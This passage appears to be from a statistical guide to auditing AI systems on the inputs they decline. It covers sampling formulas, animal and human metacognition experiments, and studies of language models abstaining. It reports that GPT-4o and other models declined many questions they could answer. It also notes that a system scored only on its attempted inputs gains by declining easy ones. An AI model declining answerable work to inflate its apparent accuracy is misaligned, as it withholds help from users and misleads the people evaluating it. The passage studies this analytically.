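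The formula assumes a very large supply of declined inputs. When the draw takes a noticeable share of the supply, the standard error is multiplied by about √(1 − n/N), where N is the number declined. Drawing 200 from 4,000 reduces it by only 2.5%, but if the system had declined just 500 inputs, about 165 attempts would give the same standard error as 246 from a very large supply. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population. An auditor who likewise treats the 10,000 inputs as a sample of future work must add the sampling error of those inputs, which is only 0.3 points and barely changes the total.

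These intervals rely on a normal approximation, which can fail in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of 100 questions and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a system gets all of 20 forced attempts right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that avoids this problem. For 20 right out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. For 160 out of 200, it is 73.9% to 85.0%, close to the result from the normal approximation.

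### Testing whether declined inputs are harder

Sometimes the auditor only wants to know whether accuracy is lower on declined inputs than on attempted ones. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. In the example, the auditor has already scored all 6,000 attempts, so the 95% accuracy on attempted inputs is a known benchmark, p₀. If the true accuracy on declined inputs is p₁, the number of forced attempts needed for 80% power is approximately

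n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, split equally between the two directions, and the 0.84 sets the power. The formula gives 26 attempts for a true accuracy of 80% and 185 for 90%, about seven times as many, because the difference to detect is smaller.

Exact binomial calculations give less favourable results. In the table, the threshold for calling the declined inputs harder is the smallest number of wrong answers that keeps the chance of doing so mistakenly at or below 2.5%.

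| Forced attempts | True accuracy | Wrong answers needed | Chance of false alarm | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 80% | 5 | 0.9% | 62% |
| 33 | 80% | 5 | 2.3% | 82% |
| 185 | 90% | 16 | 2.4% | 76% |
| 200 | 90% | 17 | 2.4% | 79% |

The approximation is inaccurate at 26 forced attempts because the number of wrong answers must be a whole number. A cut-off of four would give a false-alarm rate of 3.9%, which is too high, so the auditor has to use five, which reduces power. An auditor who only wants to detect whether declined inputs are harder, and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate in that direction, can use a cut-off of four and has 79% power.

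A test that finds no difference may have been too small. With 26 forced attempts and a cut-off of five errors, the auditor would detect a true accuracy of 90% only 11% of the time. The auditor also needs more attempts if the benchmark is uncertain. For example, scoring may be so expensive that the auditor can check only a sample of the inputs the system chose to attempt. By the normal approximation, the auditor then needs about 73 inputs of each kind, forced and chosen, to distinguish 80% accuracy from 95%, and about 432 of each to distinguish 90% from 95%.

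### Finding a rare kind of declined input

An average can hide a small group of inputs that the system handles very badly. If a certain kind makes up a share q of the declined inputs, the chance that n random draws miss it entirely is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − q)

If one kind of input makes up 5% of declined inputs, 59 random draws give a 95% chance of including at least one example of it. If it makes up 1%, the same chance takes 299 draws. Either sample would contain only about three examples on average, which is too few to estimate the system's accuracy on that kind well. The auditor must also be able to recognise the kind when it appears.

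The same formula gives the *rule of three*. If something never occurs in n draws, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true rate is no more than about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3. For example, if none of 200 forced answers contains a dangerous error, the upper limit on the rate of such errors among declined inputs is about 1.5%. If the system gets none of 30 forced attempts right, its accuracy on declined inputs is probably below 10%.

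### Comparing the designs

Drawing from the declined inputs makes better use of forced attempts than removing the option to decline in advance. Suppose the auditor removes the option on m random inputs. If a is overall accuracy, its standard error is √(a(1 − a)/m), which is 2.2 points when a is 0.89 and m is 200. Converting this to accuracy on declined inputs divides the error by the declined share, d, which is 0.4 here, so 2.2 points become 5.5. (This treats coverage and accuracy on attempted inputs as known, which is nearly true when the system handles the other 9,800 inputs as usual.)

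Setting the two designs' variances equal shows how many attempts the less efficient one needs:

a(1 − a) ÷ (m × d²) = p(1 − p) ÷ n

m ÷ n = a(1 − a) ÷ (d² × p(1 − p)) = 0.0979 ÷ (0.16 × 0.16) = 3.82

Matching 200 draws from the declined inputs therefore takes about 765 forced attempts. Only 40% of forced attempts fall on inputs the system would have declined, which alone would raise the number to 500. The rest of the increase comes from chance variation in the results on inputs it would have attempted anyway. An auditor can identify those inputs and set them aside by giving the system each random input twice, once with the option to decline and once without.

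| Design | Standard error on declined inputs, 200 forced attempts | Standard error on overall accuracy | Forced attempts needed to match the first design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the declined inputs | 2.8 points | 1.1 points | 200 |
| Give random inputs twice | 4.5 points | 1.8 points | 500 |
| Remove the option in advance | 5.5 points | 2.2 points | 765 |

The difference grows as the system declines less. At 95% coverage and with the same two accuracies, removing the option to decline takes about 135 times as many forced attempts as drawing them from the declined inputs.

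Removing the option to decline helps an auditor compare two systems, which will usually decline different inputs. If both must attempt the same random inputs, the auditor can compare their scores on each input, which cancels out some of the variation due to hard and easy inputs. In an example by Miller, where the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third. Detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power still takes 969 questions.

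### Stratified draws

An auditor can often improve precision by dividing the declined inputs into groups, or strata, and drawing from each one separately. This removes the chance variation in how many inputs of each kind end up in the draw. The squared standard error becomes the sum, over the groups, of

(group's share)² × p(1 − p) ÷ (draws from the group)

where p is now accuracy within the group.

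In the earlier example, 1,000 of the declined forms came from hospitals, with 50% accuracy, and 3,000 came from other senders, with 90% accuracy. A simple random draw of 200 forms has a standard error of 2.83 percentage points. Drawing 50 hospital forms and 150 others, in proportion to their numbers, reduces it to 2.55 points, so about 163 forms drawn this way would match 200 drawn simply. The standard error is smallest when each group's draw is proportional to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's accuracy. That gives 71 hospital forms and 129 others, with a standard error of 2.47 points.

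That allocation gains little over the proportional draw, and the auditor would have to guess the two accuracies to find it. Drawing 100 from each group gives 2.57, which is almost as good, and measures accuracy on the hospital forms with a standard error of 5 points instead of 7. Dividing the inputs into groups helps most when accuracy differs widely between them, and doesn't help when every group has the same accuracy.

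### Clustered inputs

Declined inputs often come in related groups, such as several questions about one document or many forms from one clinic. It may be convenient to draw whole groups, but results within a group tend to be alike, so each additional input adds less information. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this likeness. It is 0 when results in the same group are no more alike than results in different groups, and 1 when they are identical. Drawing m inputs from each group multiplies the variance by the *design effect*:

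design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If the auditor draws 20 senders and takes 10 forms from each, with ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 200 forms then give about as much precision as 105 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 2.8 to 3.9 percentage points.

The correction can be much larger. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small language model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by varying the details of a limited number of templates. Across draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, confidence intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score in only 51% of draws.

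With an estimated ρ of 0.74, the formula above predicted that the standard deviation would rise by a factor of 2.8, but it rose by a factor of 3.5 in held-out data. Qiu traced the difference to the small supply of templates. A draw from 100 templates used up much of that supply, so it varied less than the formula assumed. A calculation that allowed for this predicted a factor of 3.49, close to the measured 3.52. Grouping mattered less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories, where ρ was typically about 0.04. Still, 40 tasks from two of the repositories were equivalent to only about 26 tasks drawn at random.

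A simple random draw from the full list of declined inputs needs no such correction as long as the auditor wants to know only about the inputs on that list. If the auditor also wants to predict accuracy on forms from new clinics, the number of clinics on the list limits the precision, and standard errors that allow for clustering can be much larger than ordinary ones. Miller reports one three times as large for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

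### Repeated runs

When a language model's answers vary from run to run, the auditor could give it each drawn input several times and average the results, but this reduces only the variation between runs. If the auditor draws n inputs and runs each one K times, the variance of the estimate is

(variance between inputs + average variance between runs ÷ K) ÷ n

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts by giving 99 programming problems to 16 models, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed or failed all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. The models ran at a fairly low temperature, which limits randomness, and repeats would help more at a higher one.

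Forcing attempts on new inputs is usually better than repeating attempts on the same ones. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.74, so 40 declined inputs with five runs each would give about as much information as 50 inputs run once, not 200. An auditor who treated all 200 results as independent would report an interval about half as wide as it should be.

Repeat runs are worthwhile when an input costs much more to prepare than to run, for instance when an expert must first work out the correct answer. With the costs and variances in the programming study, a second run is worthwhile once preparing a problem costs about 3.5 times as much as running it, and five runs are optimal at about 88 times. Lowering the temperature to get steadier answers is not a substitute. Miller points out that it alters the model's behaviour and can shift its average score.

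### Checking results as they arrive

The calculations so far assume that the auditor fixes the size of the draw in advance. An auditor may instead want to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but repeating an ordinary test as results come in raises the chance of a false alarm. If the auditor runs a 5% test after each of five equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, and it keeps rising with more tests. Confidence intervals have the same problem. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) notes that a standard interval has its stated coverage only at a sample size chosen beforehand.

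A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It gives a new interval after every attempt, and the chance that any interval in the whole sequence misses the true value is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, developed a version for draws from a finite collection, which suits a list of declined inputs. In its simplest form, the interval after t attempts contains every possible total of right answers among the 4,000 for which the chance of getting exactly the observed number of right answers is more than 0.05/(t + 1).

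Suppose the system gets 28 of the first 35 forced attempts right. If its accuracy on the 4,000 declined inputs were 95%, the chance of exactly seven wrong answers would be about 0.12%, which is below 0.05/36, or 0.14%. The auditor can rule out 95% and stop. The disadvantage is a wider interval. After 200 attempts with 160 right, the confidence sequence runs from about 70% to 88%, while the fixed-size interval runs from 74.5% to 85.5%. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) gives confidence sequences for scores with partial credit, and Choe and colleagues describe one for their estimator of the counterfactual score.

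The auditor could also stop once the interval is narrow enough, whatever the estimated accuracy. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) studies such rules for language models and warns that they require the items to be in random order. An auditor who works through the declined inputs by date, for instance, might stop before reaching a harder batch.

Many of these methods can be interpreted as betting. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against a claim, at odds that would give no expected profit if the claim were true. If the claim were true, the stake would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 is evidence against the claim at the 5% level. To bet on 80% accuracy against a claim of 95%, the auditor multiplies the stake by 0.20/0.05 = 4 after each wrong answer and by 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 after each right one. Five wrong answers in 25 attempts would bring the stake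 to about 33.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use such bets for audits in which earlier results determine which cases the auditor checks next. The audits look for a failure mode, which they define as a sufficiently large group of inputs on which accuracy falls below a threshold. In some experiments, 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion. In one test, they audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its output matched human readers' answers 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement.

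Such a small number cannot replace the 246 attempts in the first calculation. An auditor who seeks out hard cases gets a deliberately unrepresentative sample, and the researchers state that arbitrary sampling of this kind cannot test average performance. To estimate accuracy on declined inputs, the auditor must keep these cases separate from the random draw.

An auditor can choose inputs based on earlier results and still get a valid average if they know each input's draw probability and weight the results accordingly. Hsu and Shekhar tested several rules that used the records of older models to choose the most informative questions for a new one. On some of their synthetic datasets, drawing every question with equal probability worked better. The more elaborate rules did worse when the predictions were poor or when they gave some questions a very small chance of selection.

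### Adding machine-made predictions

When scoring is the main expense, an auditor can combine a small number of human scores with many cheap machine scores. Suppose the system attempts all 4,000 declined forms, a second model judges every answer, and experts score a random 200. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the experts' scores to correct the judge:

estimate = judge's average over all 4,000 + average of (expert's score − judge's score) over the 200

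As with the doubly robust formula, the random draw removes the judge's bias. The standard error depends on how much the differences between the expert's and the judge's grades vary. If the judge is right about 90% of both the correct and the incorrect answers, its average is 74%, 6 points too low. After the correction, the estimate is centred on 80% and has a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 2.8.

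A poor judge can make the estimate worse than one based on the experts alone. A refinement called PPI++, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes as "power-tuning", adjusts how much the judge's scores contribute. In effect, the auditor multiplies the scores by a factor λ in both parts of the formula, choosing λ to minimise the variance. The table assumes that the true accuracy is 80% and that the judge is equally reliable on right and wrong answers.

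| Judge's accuracy | Standard error without tuning | Standard error with tuning | Expert scores alone that would match the tuned estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 2.8 points | – | 200 |
| 68% | 3.8 points | 2.7 points | 219 |
| 90% | 2.2 points | 1.9 points | 428 |

Some judges do have an accuracy near 68%. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers 68.34% of the time. Preferences are partly a matter of taste, so a judge may do better when answers are plainly right or wrong. But a judge may find the declined inputs hard for the same reasons the system did, and its accuracy on easier inputs would then overstate how much it can help.

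An auditor can combine machine predictions with continuous checking. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) builds one confidence sequence for the average machine score and another for the average correction, then adds the two. The intervals remain valid under any policy for choosing which answers a person checks, as long as the auditor knows the probability of each check.

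## Forced trials with animals and examinees

Since the 1990s, psychologists have used forced attempts to find out whether animals and people can tell which tests they are likely to fail. Subjects may decline some tests but must take others, and researchers compare their accuracy on the two kinds. An audit of the inputs an AI system declines uses the same arithmetic. The experiments also show how hard it is to learn why a subject declined.

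### Comparing chosen and forced tests

Animals can't report feeling unsure as people can, so researchers infer their uncertainty from their behaviour. According to *Metacognition in Animals* (2009), a common approach is to see whether an animal declines a test when it does not know the answer, particularly if declining leads to another desirable outcome. An animal that does this may have *metacognition*, the ability to monitor its own thinking.

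Declining is weak evidence by itself, because an animal might decline when it is tired, or at random. Researchers therefore remove the option on some trials, just as an auditor can remove it in advance on a random share of inputs. An animal that declines at random will be about as accurate on the tests it chooses as on the forced ones. An animal that declines the tests it would probably fail will do better on the tests it chooses. Rearranging the accuracy identity shows how much better:

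accuracy on chosen tests − accuracy on forced tests = share declined × (accuracy on chosen tests − accuracy on declined tests)

Suppose an animal gets 90% of its chosen tests right and would get 50% of its declined tests right. If it declines half of all tests, the gap between chosen and forced accuracy is 20 points. If it declines only 5%, the gap is 2 points, even though it is just as good at picking out hard tests. A small gap can therefore mean that the animal seldom declined, which matters when comparing species. Eaton, Billette and Vonk (2020), in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, cite work in which capuchin monkeys rarely or never declined when they had to judge differences such as density. Such an animal's chosen and forced accuracy would be almost equal whether or not it felt unsure.

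### Hampton's experiment with rhesus monkeys

In 2001, the psychologist Robert Hampton published an experiment of this kind with two rhesus monkeys. *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (Templer, 2009) describes the procedure. A monkey studied an image on a touchscreen and then waited, sometimes long enough to forget it. On two thirds of trials, the screen offered two icons, one for taking a memory test and one for declining it. On the other third, the monkey could only take the test. The test was to pick the studied image out of four, so a guess had a 25% chance of being right. A right answer could earn a preferred food, while declining earned a guaranteed but less preferred one.

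The monkeys were significantly more accurate on the tests they chose than on the forced ones. They declined more often after long delays and rarely after short ones. In one monkey's results, reproduced in Crystal (2019), the advantage on chosen tests was greatest when the tests were difficult. The equation above may explain why. After a short delay, the monkey remembered most images and declined few tests, so its accuracy on chosen and forced tests could differ only slightly.

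The experiment tested only two rhesus monkeys, so it provides little evidence about how common the ability is in the species. But it compared each monkey with itself, so differences in memory or motivation between the two can't explain the gap.

### Memory for the order of events

In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018) gave six male monkeys a harder task. In each trial, a monkey saw and touched five photographs in sequence. After half a second, two of the five reappeared, and the monkey had to touch the one it had seen earlier. The task is easier when more photographs separate the two in the sequence.

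The researchers forced one third of the tests and offered a choice on the other two thirds. The rewards were as follows:

| Monkey's response | Result |
|---|---|
| Takes the test and is right | Two food pellets |
| Takes the test and is wrong | No pellet, and a wait with a blank screen |
| Declines the test | One pellet, after touching a bar on the screen |

The five photographs form ten pairs. In each session of 120 trials, every pair of positions appeared in four forced trials and eight choice trials, so both conditions had the same mix of easy and hard pairs. Over 20 sessions, each monkey had 800 forced trials and 1,600 choice trials. The icons appeared only at the test, so a monkey could not study harder for trials where it could not decline.

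The monkeys were more accurate, and declined tests less often, when more photographs separated the two in the test. They were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take (p < 0.01).

However, all six monkeys had taken part in earlier metacognition experiments. Before the main test, each monkey's rates of declining hard and easy tests had to differ by 30 percentage points on two other tasks. If a monkey had previously declined almost every test or almost none, the researchers had changed the number of touches required to collect the pellet for declining, until the monkey declined between 30% and 70% of tests. The experiment therefore shows that trained monkeys can apply the skill to a new kind of memory, but not how often untrained monkeys would do so.

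### Estimating accuracy on the declined tests

Calculating the exact accuracy on declined tests requires the accuracy on chosen tests, the accuracy on forced tests and the share of tests declined. Templer and colleagues show the two accuracies only in a bar graph and do not state the share declined. They report an average accuracy of 68% in four earlier sessions that had no option to decline. If forced accuracy stayed at 68%, the identity limits the possible values of the other numbers.

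A monkey that guesses between two photographs is right half the time. The table shows how accurate a monkey would have to be on the tests it chose to take if it could only guess on the tests it declined.

| Share declined | Accuracy on chosen tests | Gap between chosen and forced |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 8 points |
| 40% | 80% | 12 points |
| 50% | 86% | 18 points |
| 60% | 95% | 27 points |

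If a monkey declined 64% of tests and would have done no better than guessing on those it declined, its accuracy on chosen tests would have to be 100%. A monkey that declined more than 64% must therefore have declined some tests on which it would have done better than guessing. If it declined 70%, it would have got at least 54% of the declined tests right. The gap in accuracy between chosen and forced tests is not enough to tell whether a monkey had forgotten the order completely or was merely less sure of it.

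Even with the missing numbers, the estimate for a single monkey would be imprecise. If a monkey declined 40% of tests and got 80% of its chosen tests right, the standard error of its accuracy on declined tests would be between 4 and 5 percentage points, so the results could barely distinguish guessing from 59% accuracy. As in an audit that removes the option in advance, the subtraction magnifies the sampling error.

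### Visible cues and reward history

The main objection to these experiments is that an animal could decline the right tests without noticing its own uncertainty, by learning that tests with a certain visible or audible feature rarely bring a reward.

Eaton and colleagues describe a study in which a dolphin had to press one paddle for a tone of exactly 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin used this paddle most when the tone was close to 2,100 Hz and so hard to classify. It may have felt unsure, or it may have learned that tones in that range often led to failure. The dolphin also wavered between paddles on hard trials, and an animal might learn to treat its own hesitation as a signal to opt out.

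Eaton and colleagues apply the same objection to Hampton's experiment. His monkeys may have learned to decline after long delays because declining was more rewarding then. On some unpredictable trials, Hampton showed no image to remember but kept the trial otherwise normal. The monkeys declined significantly more often on these trials, which the length of the delay cannot explain. Templer also takes the result as evidence against reliance on other outside cues, such as noises or bouts of grooming during the delay. The control isn't perfect, because the monkeys could see that the image was missing.

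The 2018 experiment made it hard for monkeys to use the photographs as cues to a test's difficulty. A computer drew the five photographs at random from a set of 6,000, so no particular photograph marked a test as difficult. Difficulty depended on how far apart the two photographs in a test had been in the sequence, which the monkey could know only by remembering the sequence.

Templer and colleagues also considered whether the monkeys were responding to their own slowness. The monkeys took an average of 1,565 milliseconds to decline a test and 1,367 to accept one. The share of tests they declined varied reliably with the number of photographs between the two in the test, but their response times did not. The researchers conclude that slowness could not have controlled the decision. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because a study of only six monkeys could have missed a small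 relationship.

Another possibility is *response competition*. An animal with a strong memory may answer at once, while one with a weak memory hesitates and ends up pressing the decline button. The 2018 design made this unlikely, because the photographs did not respond to touch until the monkey had accepted the test. Researchers can also ask for the decision before the animal sees the test. In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025), six monkeys judged their memory accurately both during the delay and at the time of the test.

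If an animal has learned to respond to a particular cue, its performance should suffer when the cue disappears. Templer tested this in 2009 by hiding food in one of four locations and making six monkeys wait before choosing a location. On some trials, they could decline and receive a less preferred food. The monkeys kept declining appropriately when she changed the task in three ways, two that weakened memory and one that strengthened it. Other researchers have withheld rewards and penalties until the end of a block of trials, which makes it harder for an animal to connect a stimulus with its result.

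Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) review this research in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* and report a consensus that simple associative learning cannot fully explain the behaviour. They also point out that people may rely on external cues when they judge their own knowledge, so an animal's use of such cues doesn't rule out metacognition.

Some philosophers and psychologists have a deeper objection, which better controls may not answer. An animal might decline a hard test because it feels anxious, without any awareness that it does not know the answer. Behaviour alone cannot easily distinguish being uncertain from knowing that one is uncertain. In brain research that Subias and colleagues cite, monkeys with impaired function in part of the prefrontal cortex behaved as if they did not know things they did know. This suggests that knowing something and judging that one knows it depend on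 partly separate processes.

An auditor can measure accuracy on declined inputs without settling these disputes, but the reason for declining matters for predicting what will happen under new conditions. A system that learned to decline smudged forms because they were usually hard to read may later attempt clean scans of illegible handwriting and fail. An auditor can check for this as Templer did, by changing the conditions and forcing attempts again.

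### What people know and what they choose to report

Experiments with people can separate three things that affect which answers a person gives: how much they know, how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones (which psychologists call *monitoring*), and how sure they must be before answering (a threshold). In a method that Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith used in 1996, people answer the same questions twice, once when they may withhold answers and once when they must answer every question.

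The following hypothetical results show why both sets of answers are necessary. Four people each face 100 questions.

| Person | Right when forced to answer all | Questions answered by choice | Right among those answered | Right among those withheld, when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 | 60 | 48 (80%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Ben | 44 | 40 | 32 (80%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Clara | 60 | 60 | 36 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
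| David | 60 | 30 | 27 (90%) | 33 of 70 (47%) |

Anna and Ben are equally accurate on the questions they choose to answer, but the forced answers show that Ben knows less. Clara knows as much as Anna and withholds as many answers, but she is poor at judging which of her answers are right, so withholding doesn't improve her accuracy. David also knows as much as Anna, but he answers only when he is very sure.

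David and Anna have the same total, but David is more accurate both on the questions he answers and on those he withholds. This is because he withholds 30 questions that Anna would answer, and he would get 21 of them (70%) right. These questions are harder than the ones he still answers but easier than the ones Anna withholds. Similarly, a new version of a system may do better on its declined inputs because it has become more capable, or because it has become more cautious and begun to decline easier inputs. An auditor could distinguish the two by measuring the system's accuracy when it has to attempt every input, because caution alone does not change that.

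Goldsmith and Koriat (2003) report in *Dolphins on the Witness Stand* that, in their experiments, people who could withhold answers were substantially more accurate in what they reported than people who had to answer. When the incentive for accuracy was stronger, those who could withhold answers withheld more and were even more accurate. Goldsmith and Koriat see a parallel in monkeys and dolphins, which are also more likely to be right when they choose to answer than when they decline.

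### Penalties and omitted test items

A simple calculation gives the threshold that would earn a subject the highest average reward. Suppose a right answer earns b, a wrong answer costs w, and declining earns s. The subject should answer if its chance of being right is more than

(s + w) ÷ (b + w)

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one point and withholding earns nothing, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong answer loses ten points, the threshold rises to 91%. In the 2018 monkey experiment, the threshold was (1 + 0) ÷ (2 + 0), or 50%. That was also the chance of guessing correctly, so a monkey could not earn more pellets per trial by declining, even when it had forgotten the sequence. It could still save time by avoiding the blank screen that followed a wrong answer, or it may have preferred a guaranteed reward.

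Many multiple-choice examinations have used a penalty with the same property. On a question with k options, a wrong answer loses 1/(k − 1) of a mark. With five options, that is a quarter of a mark, and the threshold is 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 20%, the same as the chance of a correct guess. An examinee with no idea therefore neither gains nor loses on average by guessing, while one who can rule out even one wrong option has a 25% chance of being right and should answer.

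The penalty is fair to cautious examinees only if they would do no better than chance on the questions they omit. Researchers can check this by asking examinees to go back and answer those questions. Suppose an examinee omitted 20 five-option questions. If they would get 4 right, they would lose 4 marks for the 16 wrong answers, so omitting the questions made no difference to their score. If they would get 6 right, they would lose only 3.5 marks for the 14 wrong answers and gain 2.5 marks overall. Their score would then depend on caution as well as knowledge, and a bolder student who knew no more would score higher.

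Twenty questions are too few to distinguish 30% accuracy from 20% for one student. By the normal approximation, doing so with 80% power takes about 137 omitted questions, and more if they come from a few students whose results tend to be alike. Timing can also affect the result. A student who returns to a question has had a second look at it and may have found a clue elsewhere in the examination, so the success rate could be higher than if the student had guessed the first time.

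These reward schemes differ from one in which an auditor judges an AI system only by its accuracy on the inputs it attempts. A monkey that declined an order test with an 80% chance of success gave up 0.6 of a pellet on average, and an examinee who omitted a question with the same chance would lose an average of three quarters of a mark. But a system with 95% accuracy on attempted inputs would raise that figure by declining any input it had less than a 95% chance of getting right. As its accuracy rose, it could benefit from declining still easier inputs. The monkeys and examinees had no such reason to decline tests they would probably pass, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how many easy inputs such a system would decline.

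## What language models do when the option to decline is removed

Researchers have adapted the animal experiments to language models. In these tests, models tend to decline questions they are less likely to get right, but they also decline many that they answer correctly when they can't decline.

### GPT-4o with and without an option to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. In a forced run, the model had to choose one of the four. In a free run on the same questions, it could also abstain by choosing a fifth option.

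| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced run | 637 | 363 | – |
| Free run | 300 | 134 | 566 |

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, it declined more than half of the questions and got 300 of the 434 it attempted right (69.1%), a gain of 5.4 percentage points.

Comparing the two runs gives an estimate of GPT-4o's accuracy on the 566 questions it declined. If it was equally accurate in both runs on the 434 questions it chose to attempt, it got 300 of those right in the forced run. Its other 337 right answers in that run were then to questions it later declined, an accuracy of 59.5%, compared with 25% for random choice. Kumaran and colleagues do not report this figure. The estimate needs the assumption of equal accuracy because the paper and its supplement give totals for each run and do not match each forced answer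 with the later decision to abstain.

Accuracy on declined questions could be anywhere from 36% to 100% based on the totals alone, but another figure in the paper narrows that range. GPT-4o's forced answer matched its top choice among the four real answers in the free run on 82% of all questions, and on a higher share of those it attempted. Only a changed answer can go from right to wrong or the reverse, so this happened on at most 78 of the 434 attempted questions. That puts accuracy on declined questions between 46% and 73%.

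The researchers ran the same test on three other models. The table uses their counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions because a few percentages in the supplement do not match those counts.

| Model | Right when forced to answer all | Coverage in the free run | Accuracy on attempted | Estimated accuracy on declined | Limits from the totals alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 43.4% | 69.1% | 59.5% | 36–100% |
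| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 72.8% | 57.1% | 49.6% | 0–100% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 18.0% | 76.7% | 65.7% | 61–83% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 56.2% | 71.4% | 58.7% | 22–100% |

The result for DeepSeek is the firmest because it declined so many questions. It got 677 questions right in the forced run. Even if those included all 180 it had originally attempted, the other 497 were among the 820 it had declined, so it got at least 60.6% of the declined questions right.

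All four models are older than today's leading systems. The researchers chose models that answer without extended reasoning, so the figures may not apply to a current model that works through a question before deciding whether to answer.

### How the change of prompt could distort the estimate

The prompt for the free run added a fifth option, a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, and an instruction to abstain if the model saw no clearly correct one. In fact, every question had a correct answer. Because of the warning, some abstentions may mean that the model rejected all four answers, not that it couldn't choose between them. If the prompt had offered the option without the warning, the models might have declined fewer questions, and different ones.

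The warning may also have changed the answers the models gave. If GPT-4o's accuracy on the 434 attempted questions was five points lower in the forced run than in the free run, at 64.1%, its estimated accuracy on the declined questions would rise from 59.5% to 63.4%. This is about the same as on the attempted questions, so the totals alone do not prove that the declined questions were harder.

Another experiment kept the free-run prompt throughout and used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it processes a question. The researchers derived the pattern by comparing questions on which Gemma was confident with questions on which it was not, then used it to raise or lower Gemma's confidence on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0% at the highest, while its accuracy on attempted questions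 fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

In effect, the steering made Gemma attempt questions it would otherwise have declined. At the lowest setting, Gemma attempted 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right, or 19.8% of all questions. At the highest setting, it attempted 93.0% and got 53.7% of those right, or 49.9% of all questions. It attempted an extra 59.5% of the questions and gained 30.1 percentage points in right answers. If steering did not change its accuracy on the questions it attempted at both settings, it got about 51% of the extra questions right, close to the 49.6% in the table.

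### Confidence, difficulty and the decision to abstain

If models declined the questions that were hardest for them, an auditor could treat a high rate of declining as a sign of difficulty. Kumaran and colleagues tested how closely declining tracks difficulty. They estimated each question's difficulty for GPT-4o directly, by asking it 20 times with the answers in different orders and recording how often the model was right. They also recorded the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its chosen answer in the forced run. They rescaled these probabilities so that, for example, answers given with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time.

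Confidence predicted abstention far better than difficulty did. On a measure of fit where 0 is no better than giving every question the same chance of abstention, confidence scored 0.106 and difficulty 0.019. When the researchers combined all their predictors, the effect of confidence was about ten times that of difficulty. A 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Difficulty may have predicted abstention less well because its score averages over many orders of the answers, while confidence reflects a single run.

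Even confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. Prediction improved when the researchers added a rating from a separate prompt, in which the model saw its own answer and chose a phrase such as "likely" or "almost certain". These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. When one right and one wrong GPT-4o answer are picked at random, the calibrated confidence is higher for the right one about 75% of the time, but the rating is higher only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet each measure predicted GPT-4o's abstentions about equally well. Abstention was therefore related to a signal that has little to do with accuracy, which may be one reason GPT-4o declined so many questions it could answer.

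GPT-4o was also cautious. The paper reports that it abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%, although the coefficients printed for confidence alone imply about 56%. At either level of confidence, its answers were usually right. It was similarly cautious when the researchers told it to abstain below a stated confidence. With a threshold of 46%, it still abstained about half the time when its confidence was 80%.

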